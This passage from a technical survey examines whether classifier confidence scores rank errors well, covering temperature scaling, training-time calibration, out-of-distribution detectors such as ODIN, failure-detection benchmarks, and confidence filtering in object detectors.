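One experiment used Gemma 3, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on the multiple-choice exam questions of the MMLU benchmark. The average gap was 0.107 over all questions, 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. A random order gives a gap of at most 0.37, so the model's confidence closed at most 14% of the gap on the noisiest questions. The questions were sorted by how well people and language models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter may also contain questions that are clear to people but hard for models.

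### How temperature scaling can change the order

Temperature scaling, the most widely used correction, divides all the logits by one number $T$ before the softmax. The engineer picks the $T$ that best fits the validation labels. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and one below 1 raises it. The predicted class stays the same. If the logit of rival class $j$ is $g_j$ below the top one, the confidence is

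$$s_T=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j \exp(-g_j/T)}.$$

With two classes, the top class has only one other class to compete with, so a larger $g$ means higher confidence at every temperature and the ranking can't change. The ranking can change when a network chooses among more classes, such as ten. Suppose that for input A, the second-highest logit is 1 below the highest and the rest are far lower, while for input B, all nine other logits are 3 below the highest.

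| Temperature | Confidence for A | Confidence for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

At a temperature of 1, B's nine weak rivals together take more probability than A's single strong one, so the network is less confident about B. Lowering the temperature shrinks the weak rivals' probabilities much faster, and below about 0.91 the network is more confident about B than about A. Near zero, the order depends only on how far the top class is ahead of its closest rival. Which order is better for detecting errors depends on whether the network's errors come mostly from one close rival or from many distant ones.

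Two inputs swap whenever the temperature at which they have equal confidence lies between 1 and the fitted temperature. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps affect very few inputs, because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. This understates how often swaps can happen, since the fitted temperature does not have to equal one of those temperatures. Experiments are needed to find out how many pairs swap.

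In their own experiments, the effect was tiny. They tested three networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and StanfordCars, a set of photographs of 196 types of car. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), gives these results for the cars, with the average gap first and the ECE second:

| Network | Softmax confidence | After temperature scaling | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.176 / 0.110 | 0.177 / 0.025 | 0.159 / 0.025 |
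| ResNet-18 | 0.030 / 0.040 | 0.029 / 0.027 | 0.022 / 0.025 |
| WideResNet-50 | 0.026 / 0.017 | 0.026 / 0.017 | 0.020 / 0.015 |

On the small network, temperature scaling removed more than three quarters of the calibration error but did not change the gap. The ensemble reduced the gap for all three networks. Higher accuracy may explain some of this reduction, because averaging five networks changes their answers as well as their confidence. Temperature scaling does not change any answers, so comparing it with the plain softmax isolates the effect on ranking.

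Rabanser and Papernot also tested whether a ResNet-18's internal features contained information about its errors that its confidence did not reflect. They trained a small second network on those features to predict whether each answer was wrong, and compared its squared error with that of the confidence. On CIFAR-100, the second network gained a large advantage during training over both plain and temperature-scaled softmax confidence, but almost none over the ensemble. Although squared error depends on calibration as well as ranking, the advantage remained after temperature scaling, so the second network probably identified errors that the confidence ranked badly.

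### Why two studies disagree about temperature scaling

Other researchers have reached opposite conclusions about temperature scaling. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2022), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues tested it on four types of network trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Fitting the temperature on validation data slightly lowered the error AUROC. Even picking the best temperature on the test set itself barely improved it.

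In *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022) tested 484 published networks on ImageNet. Temperature scaling raised the error AUROC of most networks and lowered it for a few. Galil et al. describe the gains as large and consistent.

They observed that the networks whose ranking improved tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, which means that those networks had been underconfident. Zhu and colleagues describe the networks in their own study as overconfident, and overconfident networks normally need a temperature above 1. This difference may explain much of the disagreement.

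The number of classes matters too. Suppose an ImageNet network gives each of the 999 other classes a logit 9 below that of the top class. Together they take 11% of the probability at a temperature of 1, but only about 0.0015% at 0.5. If the size of this long tail is only weakly related to whether the answer is correct, removing it improves the ranking. A temperature above 1 makes the tail heavier. CIFAR-10 has only nine other classes, so the tail is short and removing it helps less. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

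Galil and colleagues also compared calibration and ranking across 484 networks. Those with a higher error AUROC tended to have a lower ECE (rank correlation −0.5). Within the ResNet family (33 networks), better ranking usually came with better calibration (−0.74), but within the XCiT family (28 networks) it usually came with worse calibration (0.76). An engineer who picked an XCiT network for its low ECE would therefore tend to choose one that was worse at identifying its own errors.

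Picking a network by its AURC can also mislead. The large network EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher accuracy and a better AURC than the vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM, but it could not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage because some of its most confident answers were wrong. The transformer was more than 95% accurate whenever it answered fewer than half of the images.

### Separate corrections for each class

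Some corrections have separate settings for each class. Vector scaling, for example, adjusts each class's logit separately. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), by Le-Coz, Herbin and Adjed, shows that such methods overfit when there are many classes. Applying a two-class method such as histogram binning to many classes also usually requires one correction per class, and 25,000 ImageNet validation images include only 25 of each class.

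Even if the correction for every class is strictly increasing, images from different classes can swap places in the ranking when the corrections differ. This improves the ranking if the network is more overconfident about some classes than others, but with so few images per class, the differences between corrections may be mostly due to chance. If a classifier is right 80% of the time on a class, its observed accuracy on 25 predictions has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so two equally reliable classes could easily end up with confidences 10 points apart.

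Histogram binning, vector scaling and the more flexible Dirichlet scaling are standard ways to improve calibration. Rabanser and Papernot report that all three consistently lowered the error AUROC in experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues.

Le-Coz and colleagues propose a simpler approach called Top-versus-All. It fits a single correction for whether the predicted class is correct, so all 25,000 images contribute to it. It also changes how the engineer fits a temperature. The ordinary loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. When the answer is wrong, minimizing this loss raises the probability of the true class and lowers the confidence only indirectly. Top-versus-All uses $-\log(1-s)$ for wrong answers, where $s$ is the confidence, so it penalizes a confident error directly. Top-versus-All improves calibration, but it still can't improve the ranking if the single correction is a strictly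 increasing function of the confidence.

### Calibration methods used during training

An engineer can also try to get calibrated scores by changing how she trains the network. This changes the network itself, so its ranking can get much better or much worse. Zhu and colleagues tested several popular methods, including these:

- Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with correspondingly blended labels.
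- Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the true class with a lower one. With ten classes, a typical target is 91% for the true class and 1% for each of the others.
- Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently.

These methods improved calibration. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, mixup lowered the ECE from 0.041 to 0.030, and focal loss lowered it to 0.016. The table shows how they affected error detection. The middle column gives the share of errors that the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the correct answers.

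| Training | Error AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Errors accepted, CIFAR-10 | Error AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.908 | 45% | 0.850 |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 41% | 0.840 |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 45% | 0.829 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 46% | 0.842 |

Label smoothing harmed error detection the most. Its excess AURC on CIFAR-10 was 0.023, nearly three times the 0.008 of standard training, probably because it removes information about how hard each image is. Standard training keeps raising confidence, so an easy image may reach 0.9999 while a harder one stays at 0.98. Label smoothing gives both a target of 0.91, which shrinks the difference that would have marked the harder image as riskier.

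The harm was smaller on harder datasets. Across the four networks, label smoothing lowered the error AUROC by 0.06 to 0.09 on CIFAR-10 but by only 0.01 to 0.02 on CIFAR-100. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, standard training gave an error AUROC of 0.859, and none of the three methods lowered it by more than about 0.011.

The harm also depends on the threshold. At the lenient threshold in the table, the mixup network let through slightly fewer errors than the standard one. The same was true of the other three networks on CIFAR-10, although most of the differences are within the variation between training runs. Since mixup's overall AUROC was lower, it must have done worse at stricter thresholds, which matter most to a system that needs a very low error rate.

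Mixup can be the better choice overall when it makes the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the AURC of three of the four networks, although it slightly worsened the error AUROC of all four. Those three networks would make fewer errors at a typical coverage because they misclassified fewer inputs overall.

Calibration and ranking can also improve together. Zhu and colleagues noticed that late in training the error AUROC fell while accuracy kept rising. They countered this with two techniques for finding weights that can change slightly with little effect on the network's answers. One averages the weights from different points in training, and the other trains the network to withstand small disturbances of its weights. With both, the ResNet's error AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.908 to 0.938, and its ECE fell from 0.041 to 0.005.

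Weight averaging alone improved error detection on another network, a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, raising the error AUROC from 0.878 to 0.892. It also made calibration slightly worse, raising the ECE from 0.072 to 0.076, so an engineer who looked only at calibration would have seen no reason to use it.

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the study to methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Many of these methods also made errors on familiar images harder to detect, because they lowered the network's confidence in correct answers.

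### Networks that stop early

Early-exit networks have extra classifiers at intermediate layers and save computing time by stopping at the first one whose confidence passes a threshold. Calibrating these classifiers does not necessarily improve the decision about when to stop, because a miscalibrated network can do better than a calibrated one.

Suppose the early classifier is right on 80 of 100 images, and the final classifier is right on those 80 and 15 others. If the early classifier gives every image a confidence of 0.80, like score A, its confidences don't distinguish the images that need more processing. Stopping early on 80 images chosen at random gives an average accuracy of 83%. An overconfident early classifier with the confidences of score B can stop on exactly the 80 images it gets right, which gives an accuracy of 95% with the same amount of computing.

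Recalibration changes the behaviour of an early-exit network if several exits share one threshold. A confidence of 0.9 at an early exit may correspond to lower accuracy than 0.9 at a later one, and recalibrating each exit separately makes the two comparable. An engineer can get the same effect without recalibration by fitting a separate threshold for each exit on validation data.

Even a perfect ranking of errors would not minimize the network's computing time. In the example, the final classifier also gets 5 of the remaining 20 images wrong, so running the later layers on those 5 wastes time. If the score instead ranked images by how much the later layers would help, the network could stop early on 85 images and still reach 95% accuracy.

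## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A classifier trained on ten kinds of object assigns one of the ten to any image, even a house number or random noise. To catch such out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, a system can treat an image as unfamiliar when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. It can then call a person or, in an automated car, raise an alarm. Engineers usually pick the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, as in *MM++* (2026), which proposes a new detector. Setting this threshold requires only familiar images, and the confidence score does not have to be a probability.

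Researchers judge a detector by its false positive rate, the share of unfamiliar images that it wrongly accepts at this threshold. They also use the OOD AUROC, which has the same formula as the error AUROC but compares unfamiliar images with familiar ones, whether or not the classifier's answers are correct.

### The softmax baseline

The simplest detector uses the largest softmax value as its confidence score. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested it on several classifiers in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

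| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Mean confidence on unfamiliar images | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Random noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| MNIST | Printed letters | 92% | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 0.91 |

The network's 91% confidence that random noise was a particular digit is absurd as a probability, but a threshold could still separate most of the noise from real digits because the network was usually even more confident about those. It classified 98% of the real digits correctly. Hendrycks and Gimpel conclude that the softmax value is misleading when viewed in isolation but still useful for detection.

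The baseline did worst when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data. One program, which labels parts of speech, was trained on articles from the *Wall Street Journal*. The baseline's OOD AUROC was 0.80 for words from tweets but only 0.61 for words from weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. The program's mean confidence on the weblogs was 93%.

### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, improved on the baseline with a method called ODIN, which works on a network that someone has already trained. It has three steps:

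1. Divide the logits by a temperature $T$, which can be as high as 1,000, and take the largest softmax value $s_T(x)$.
2. Change every pixel of the image $x$ by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises this value: $\tilde x = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \log s_T(x)\bigr)$.
3. Run the changed image through the network and compare $s_T(\tilde x)$ with the threshold.

The second step helps because the same small change usually raises the confidence of familiar images more than that of unfamiliar ones.

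With ten classes and a temperature of 1,000, the confidence is just above 0.10 for every image, so it can't be used as a probability. One of the networks, a DenseNet, was right on 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so ODIN's scores would have an ECE of about 0.85. They still separated familiar from unfamiliar images far better than the ordinary softmax did. When the unfamiliar images were crops from TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, ODIN reduced the false positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3%.

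That result, from Liang and colleagues' abstract, is among their best on photographs. The table shows how much the false positive rate varied with the network and the images.

| Network and training images | Unfamiliar images | Softmax | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 38.9% | 23.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% |
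| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 82.2% | 44.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.4% |
| DenseNet, 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% |

ODIN hardly helped in the last two rows, where the unfamiliar images look much like the training images. Liang and colleagues show that the network produced very similar outputs for an apple, which was in its training data, and a red pepper, which was not.

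Even a detector with a false positive rate of 4.3%, meaning that it accepts 4.3% of unfamiliar images as familiar, raises mostly false alarms if unfamiliar images are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 images are unfamiliar, the detector catches about 96 of them but also flags 5% of the 99,900 familiar ones, so only about 1 in 53 alarms is real.

### Why a temperature of 1,000 can help

As in the earlier example with inputs A and B, a change of temperature can reverse the order of two images. If $g_j$ is again the gap between the top logit and that of rival class $j$, the confidence at a large $T$ is approximately

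$$s_T\approx\frac{1}{K}\Bigl(1+\frac{1}{KT}\sum_j g_j\Bigr),$$

so the ranking depends on the average gap to all rivals. At a temperature of 1, by contrast, a single close rival can pull the confidence down a long way.

Liang and colleagues found that this matters for familiar images, because many classes closely resemble another class. Suppose that for a photograph of a dog, the logit for "cat" is 2 below the logit for "dog", and the other eight logits are 12 below it. Suppose also that an unfamiliar image has one high logit, and the other nine are all 5 below it.

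| Temperature | Confidence for the dog | Confidence for the unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.943 |
| 1,000 | 0.10098 | 0.10045 |

At a temperature of 1, the network is more confident about the unfamiliar image than about the dog. At 1,000 it is more confident about the dog, and a threshold of 0.1007 accepts the dog image and rejects the other. Raising the temperature beyond about 100 made little further difference in the experiments. This is consistent with the formula, because by then the average gap already determines the order.

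Temperature scaling for calibration uses the same division, but *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that its temperature is much milder. Fitting $T$ for calibration therefore produces only a small part of this reordering.

A high temperature isn't always better: when the DenseNet had to tell 80 classes of CIFAR-100 from the other 20, the best temperature was 1. Liang and colleagues found this by tuning $T$ and $\varepsilon$ on 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset before testing on the rest. In real use, the engineer may not know what the unfamiliar images will look like. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) objects that the tuning gives a separate $\varepsilon$ for each kind of unfamiliar image, and proposes a way to choose $\varepsilon$ from familiar images alone.

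The tuning explains only part of ODIN's advantage, however. Liang and colleagues also tuned the DenseNet's settings on one unfamiliar dataset and tested them on others. The worst false positive rate was 14.9%, for shrunken TinyImageNet images. Tuning on those images reduced the rate to 7.5%, while the softmax baseline's rate was 40.7%. All of these datasets were fairly unlike CIFAR-10, so the test doesn't cover unfamiliar images that resemble the training data, which are harder to detect.

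### Logits, energy and distances

Some detectors use scores that were never meant to be probabilities. One is the largest logit itself. Another is the energy, which Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, define as

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_j \exp(z_j).$$

A low energy suggests a familiar image. These scores are closely related to the softmax, because the logarithm of the softmax confidence equals the largest logit plus the energy:

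$$\log\max_k p_k=\max_k z_k+E(x).$$

Adding 5 to every logit raises the largest logit by 5 and lowers the energy by 5, and the two changes cancel in the softmax. The softmax therefore discards the overall size of the logits, which may help identify unfamiliar images. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* cites this argument as the reason for using the largest logit. Logit scores are still used, for example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), which combines several of the largest logits.

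The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images, without using the logits. Calibration compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, so it does not apply directly to a distance or an energy score until the score is converted into a number between 0 and 1. Even without that conversion, either score can rank inputs well or badly by how unlike the training data they are.

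### Detectors in recent benchmarks

Many current studies use OpenOOD, a standard benchmark with four sets of familiar images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet. According to *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), OpenOOD pairs each set with "near" and "far" unfamiliar images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near images come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contain similar photographs of other things. The far images include digits and textures.

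ODIN's large advantage over the softmax does not appear in the ImageNet results that *RankOOD* (2025) lists. These are false positive rates, averaged over the datasets in each group:

| Score | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 54.8% | 35.4% |
| Softmax with a temperature fitted for calibration | 54.8% | 34.0% |
| ODIN | 66.8% | 34.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 79.1% | 61.7% |

ODIN was slightly better than the softmax on far images and clearly worse on near ones. Calibration did not change the average for near images and only slightly changed the average for far images.

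Newer methods do better, but which one is best depends on the images. *BootOOD* (2025), which focuses on near images as the hardest case, trains the network with synthetic outliers. It reports a higher AUROC than all of OpenOOD's detectors for already trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the smaller ImageNet set. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that only its own method ranked in the top three on all four of OpenOOD's benchmarks. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), several existing detectors are strongly biased towards particular datasets. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes its detector as competitive with, but not better than, the best existing ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

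### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A classifier can be right about an unfamiliar image. For example, *MM++* counts ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R as near-out-of-distribution (near-OOD) data for a classifier trained on ImageNet. These datasets contain new photographs, corrupted photographs and artistic renditions of things from ImageNet's own classes, and a good classifier gets many of them right. A perfect detector on this benchmark would reject all of those correct answers.

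Jaeger and colleagues make this objection to OOD research in general. Most papers in the field give the detection of a classifier's errors as their purpose, but then test whether the score predicts an "outlier label", which says only where an image came from. The alternative is a "failure label", which says whether the classifier got the image wrong. They illustrate the difference with a classifier that tells apes from bears:

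- It may label an ape of a breed that was missing from the training data correctly. The outlier label could still count this image as one to reject.
- It may get an ordinary photograph of a bear wrong. The outlier label rewards a detector for accepting this image.
- It cannot be right about a meerkat or a house number, so both labels agree that the system should reject these.

It is unclear whether an ape of a new breed should count as an outlier, because there is no agreed limit to how much a familiar class can vary.

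A score designed to detect unfamiliar inputs can also help detect errors. Liang and colleagues sorted familiar CIFAR-10 images by ODIN's score and found that the DenseNet was right on about 98.5% of the highest-scoring 80% but only around 82% of the rest. But a system that withheld its answers for the lowest-scoring 20% would discard more than four correct answers for every error it caught.

### The FD-Shifts comparison

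Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark called FD-Shifts to test how well scores detect errors, whatever the cause of the error. They trained classifiers on six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), iWildCam (pictures from wildlife cameras), CAMELYON-17 (microscope images of tissue) and BREEDS (ImageNet photographs grouped into broad categories). They then tested the scores on several kinds of input:

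- ordinary test images, which come from the same source as the training data
- images with 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of intensity
- new variants of a known class, such as an unseen breed, or known classes photographed with different equipment or in a different place
- images of new classes, either related to the training classes or from a quite different dataset.

The scores came from research on uncertainty, error detection and OOD detection, and researchers rarely compare methods across these fields. The scores included the largest softmax value, the entropy, the largest logit and several scores from Monte Carlo dropout with 50 runs per image. Three others need extra training. ConfidNet, for example, is an added network that predicts the probability the classifier gave to the true class. Most tests used convolutional networks, and some used a vision transformer, which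 also allowed a comparison with the Mahalanobis distance.

They ranked the scores by AURC, where lower is better. For tests with new classes, they counted every image from a new class as an error and removed the images from familiar classes that the classifier got wrong, so the result reflects how well the score finds the new images. The table shows the AURC for the transformer trained on CIFAR-100, or on its broader categories for the test with new variants.

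| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| New variants of known classes | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| Corrupted images | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| New classes: CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| New classes: TinyImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| New classes: house numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |

The values for new classes are high partly because the test sets contain so many images from those classes. There were about 26,000 images of house numbers and 8,200 correctly classified familiar images, so even an uncertainty score that ranked them perfectly would have an AURC of about 0.42.

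No score from the literature beat the softmax across all the tests. On ordinary images, corrupted images and new variants, the softmax was usually the best score or close to it, whether taken from a single run or averaged over the dropout runs. Scores designed for OOD detection did better only on new classes. Jaeger and colleagues write that even this advantage mostly disappeared when the new classes were related to the old ones. However, the Mahalanobis distance did beat the softmax when the CIFAR-100 transformer was tested on CIFAR-10 images.

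The softmax did not always lead. On tissue images from the same hospitals as the training data, DeepGamblers, which trains the network with an option to withhold its answer, did better, with an AURC of 0.004 against the softmax's 0.010. On images from other hospitals, the softmax did better, with 0.143 against 0.218, so an engineer who had tested only on images from the original hospitals would have chosen the worse score for new ones.

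Some of these differences may come from the classifiers, since AURC depends partly on accuracy and several of the scores required their own training. Such effects can be large. For the transformer on tissue from other hospitals, averaging over dropout runs raised the AURC of the softmax from 0.063 to 0.304.

### Ties caused by rounding

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can damage the softmax ranking. Very confident outputs have softmax values so close to 1 that they round to exactly 1 when stored as 32-bit numbers. These outputs then tie, so their softmax values can't be used to rank which are more likely to be wrong. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, this rounding affected 82% of the outputs. Its error AUROC was 0.949 with 64-bit numbers, 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.693 with 16-bit numbers.

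One recommendation is to use 64-bit numbers or divide the logits by a temperature before the softmax. The temperature keeps the scores far enough from 1 to remain distinct, so it can improve their ranking here even if it doesn't make them better calibrated.

### Detecting errors in medical images

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, studied only errors on inputs similar to the training data, which they expect to make up most of what a hospital system receives. They compared nine scores for detecting these errors on images of colon tissue and kidney cells, CT slices, chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds and retinal photographs. The methods used to produce the scores included ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and a distance-based method that earlier work had found better at detecting inputs unlike the training data.

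None of the other scores consistently beat the softmax, though a score could do better on most of the datasets and still not meet that standard. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that better OOD detection or better calibration does not necessarily improve the detection of errors on familiar images. The ultrasound dataset had only 780 images, about 156 of them for testing, so chance could easily decide which score did best on it.

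Bernhardt and colleagues used the error AUROC so that an ensemble would get no credit for higher accuracy alone. Jaeger and colleagues prefer AURC because the error AUROC can reward a method that makes the classifier worse, if the extra errors are easy to detect. Both reasons are sound, since the error AUROC is suited to comparing scores for a fixed classifier and AURC to choosing a complete system. The softmax was hard to beat on either measure.

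### A threshold on corrupted images

Even when a score ranks unfamiliar images well, a threshold set earlier may not give the right error rate. Jaeger and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 using selection with guaranteed risk, the threshold search described earlier. They set a maximum error rate of 15% and fitted the threshold on clean validation images, using ConfidNet's score rather than the softmax.

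On clean test images, the error rate exceeded the 15% limit only negligibly, if at all. On corrupted images it rose above the limit, and the excess grew as the corruption intensified. Thresholds fitted with a smaller allowed probability of failure were stricter and kept the error rate within the limit up to higher levels of corruption.

The error rate can rise even if the score still ranks the corrupted images well. Suppose the system is right on 75% of clean images that score just above the threshold. If heavy blur lowers that to 50% for images with the same score, the system accepts outputs that it should now withhold. A stricter threshold might bring the error rate back below 15%, but the engineer can't use clean images to determine how strict it has to be.

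### Whether calibration would have helped

Recalibrating the score on the same clean images without changing how it ranks inputs would not have helped, because the refitted threshold would still accept the same corrupted images.

A score that stayed calibrated on corrupted images would be more useful. If $A$ is the set of accepted outputs and $c_i$ is the stated probability that output $i$ is correct, the system could tighten its threshold until

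$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}(1-c_i)\le 0.15.$$

If a system's probabilities stayed calibrated, it could use them to detect without labels that the images had become harder, which a ranking can't show. But if images with a stated confidence of 0.9 are now classified correctly only 70% of the time, the stated confidence implies an error rate of 10% among them when the actual rate is 30%.

A model that is well calibrated on clean data may be poorly calibrated when the data change. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on data with realistic changes, such as new scanners, different patients and different tissue stains. Ensembles and networks built on large pretrained models were better calibrated than single networks trained from scratch. For single networks, adding a few unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, to the recalibration data improved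 calibration the most.

Better calibration on changed data often made calibration on the original data worse. This can happen when a system uses the same temperature for every input. If corrupted images need much lower confidence than clean ones, a temperature that suits the corrupted images makes the network underconfident on the clean ones. At a fixed confidence threshold, the system then withholds more answers on both kinds of images, which an engineer could also achieve by raising the threshold.

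Some methods avoid this limit by choosing a separate temperature for each image. One uses the image's energy, and another uses its distance from the training images in the network's internal features. These corrections can change the ranking because they lower the network's confidence on unfamiliar-looking images. Roschewitz and colleagues found that recent methods designed for changed data do not necessarily calibrate better than simpler ones. They measured calibration rather than error detection, so it remains open whether the new ranking would help detect more errors.

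An engineer who can collect labelled images with the corruptions she expects can use them to set the threshold instead. The 15% limit then applies to future images with the same mix of corruptions.

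## Discarding doubtful object detections and image regions

An object detector can make many detections in one image, so a system can discard the doubtful ones and keep the rest. This works if false detections tend to get lower confidence than correct ones. Filtering may still discard some correct detections, and it can't recover objects that the detector missed.

### What a detector outputs

For each object, a detector outputs a box, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Most detectors start with far more boxes than there are objects. In *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2022), a standard Faster R-CNN detector starts with 1,000 boxes per image. It deletes those with low confidence, removes duplicates by keeping the most confident of several overlapping boxes, and limits the number that remain.

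Researchers measure how well a predicted box fits by its intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with the true box divided by the total area the two cover. If two 10 × 10 squares are offset sideways by 2, they share 80 units of area and cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67. A detection counts as true if it has the right class and its box's IoU with a real object's box reaches a set minimum, often between 0.5 and 0.75. Any other detection is false, and an object without a true detection is missed.

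A filter only deletes boxes, so it can reduce false detections but not missed objects. Huseljic and colleagues show a photograph of a giraffe that a detector overlooked, presumably because of a fence. The detector gave "background" only slightly more probability than "giraffe". A program with access to the second-best class might have recovered the giraffe, but a filter that receives only the boxes labelled as objects could not.

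### False pedestrians and deleted pedestrians

If the system keeps a false detection of a pedestrian, the car may brake needlessly. Choi, Chun and colleagues (2019) warn in *Gaussian YOLOv3* that such unexpected braking can lead to a fatal accident. Discarding a correct detection is usually much worse, because the car may hit the pedestrian.

Suppose a box has a probability $p$ of containing a real pedestrian, keeping a false one costs $c_F$, and deleting a real one costs $c_M$. Keeping the box is cheaper on average when $(1-p)\,c_F<p\,c_M$, or

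$$p>\frac{c_F}{c_F+c_M}.$$

If deleting a correct pedestrian detection is 20 times as bad as keeping a false one, the system should keep every detection with more than about a 5% chance of being correct. As with Chow's rule, an engineer needs calibrated probabilities to calculate the threshold this way, but she can instead fit it on labelled images.

For example, suppose the labelled images contain 100 pedestrians. The detector finds 95 of them and also outputs 60 false pedestrians.

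| Confidence threshold | False pedestrians kept | Real pedestrians missed | Cost if both errors cost 1 | Cost if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 5 | 65 | 160 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 6 | 31 | 145 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 210 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 20 | 23 | 403 |

The best threshold is 0.5 if both errors count equally and 0.3 if a miss counts 20 times as much. If a miss counts 100 times as much, keeping every box is best.

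### Using box uncertainty to remove false detections

YOLOv3, a fast detector, multiplies a score for whether a box contains an object by a score for the object's class. Neither score reliably shows how well the box fits. Choi and colleagues therefore modified YOLOv3 to predict a variance for each of the box's four coordinates. They scale each variance to lie between 0 and 1, and the average of the four, $\bar u$, lowers the box's confidence:

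$$s=s_{\text{object}}\times s_{\text{class}}\times(1-\bar u).$$

If the first two scores are both 0.9, a box with an uncertainty of 0.1 gets a confidence of 0.73. With an uncertainty of 0.4 it gets 0.49, and the usual threshold of 0.5 removes it.

To check that this uncertainty reflects real errors, Choi and colleagues grouped boxes around cars by their IoU. Groups with a higher IoU tended to have a lower average uncertainty. This is encouraging, but a filter depends on what share of the boxes with a given uncertainty are false, which this comparison doesn't measure. The averages also don't show how much uncertainty varies between boxes in the same group.

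They then compared the two detectors on two sets of driving images, KITTI and BDD, with a threshold of 0.5 for both. Subtracting their counts of true detections from their counts of labelled objects gives the numbers of missed objects.

| Dataset | Labelled objects | False detections, before → after | Missed objects, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 17,607 | 1,681 → 985 | 4,032 → 3,047 |
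| BDD | 185,578 | 86,380 → 51,296 | 128,317 → 125,854 |

Gaussian YOLOv3 had about 41% fewer false detections on both datasets and ran almost as fast. No experiment tests the filter on its own, but it can't account for the whole improvement, because the number of missed objects fell too. Choi and colleagues also changed the training objective, and they credit this change for some of the newly found objects. The new scores may also have changed which of several overlapping boxes survived.

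Using a threshold of 0.5 for both detectors also favours the new one on false detections, because multiplying by $1-\bar u$ lowers every score and so makes the same threshold stricter. A higher threshold on the original YOLOv3 would have removed some false detections too. The stricter threshold can't explain the whole improvement, since mean average precision, which summarises results over many thresholds, also rose by 3.1 points on KITTI and 3.5 on BDD.

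A "false" detection can still contain a real pedestrian. BDD requires an IoU of at least 0.75, so a loose box around a person counts as both a false detection and a missed object. Deleting the box lowers the number of false detections but may remove the car's only evidence that someone is there. It may be safer to keep the box and add a margin around it, but the margin will only be the right size if the uncertainty is calibrated.

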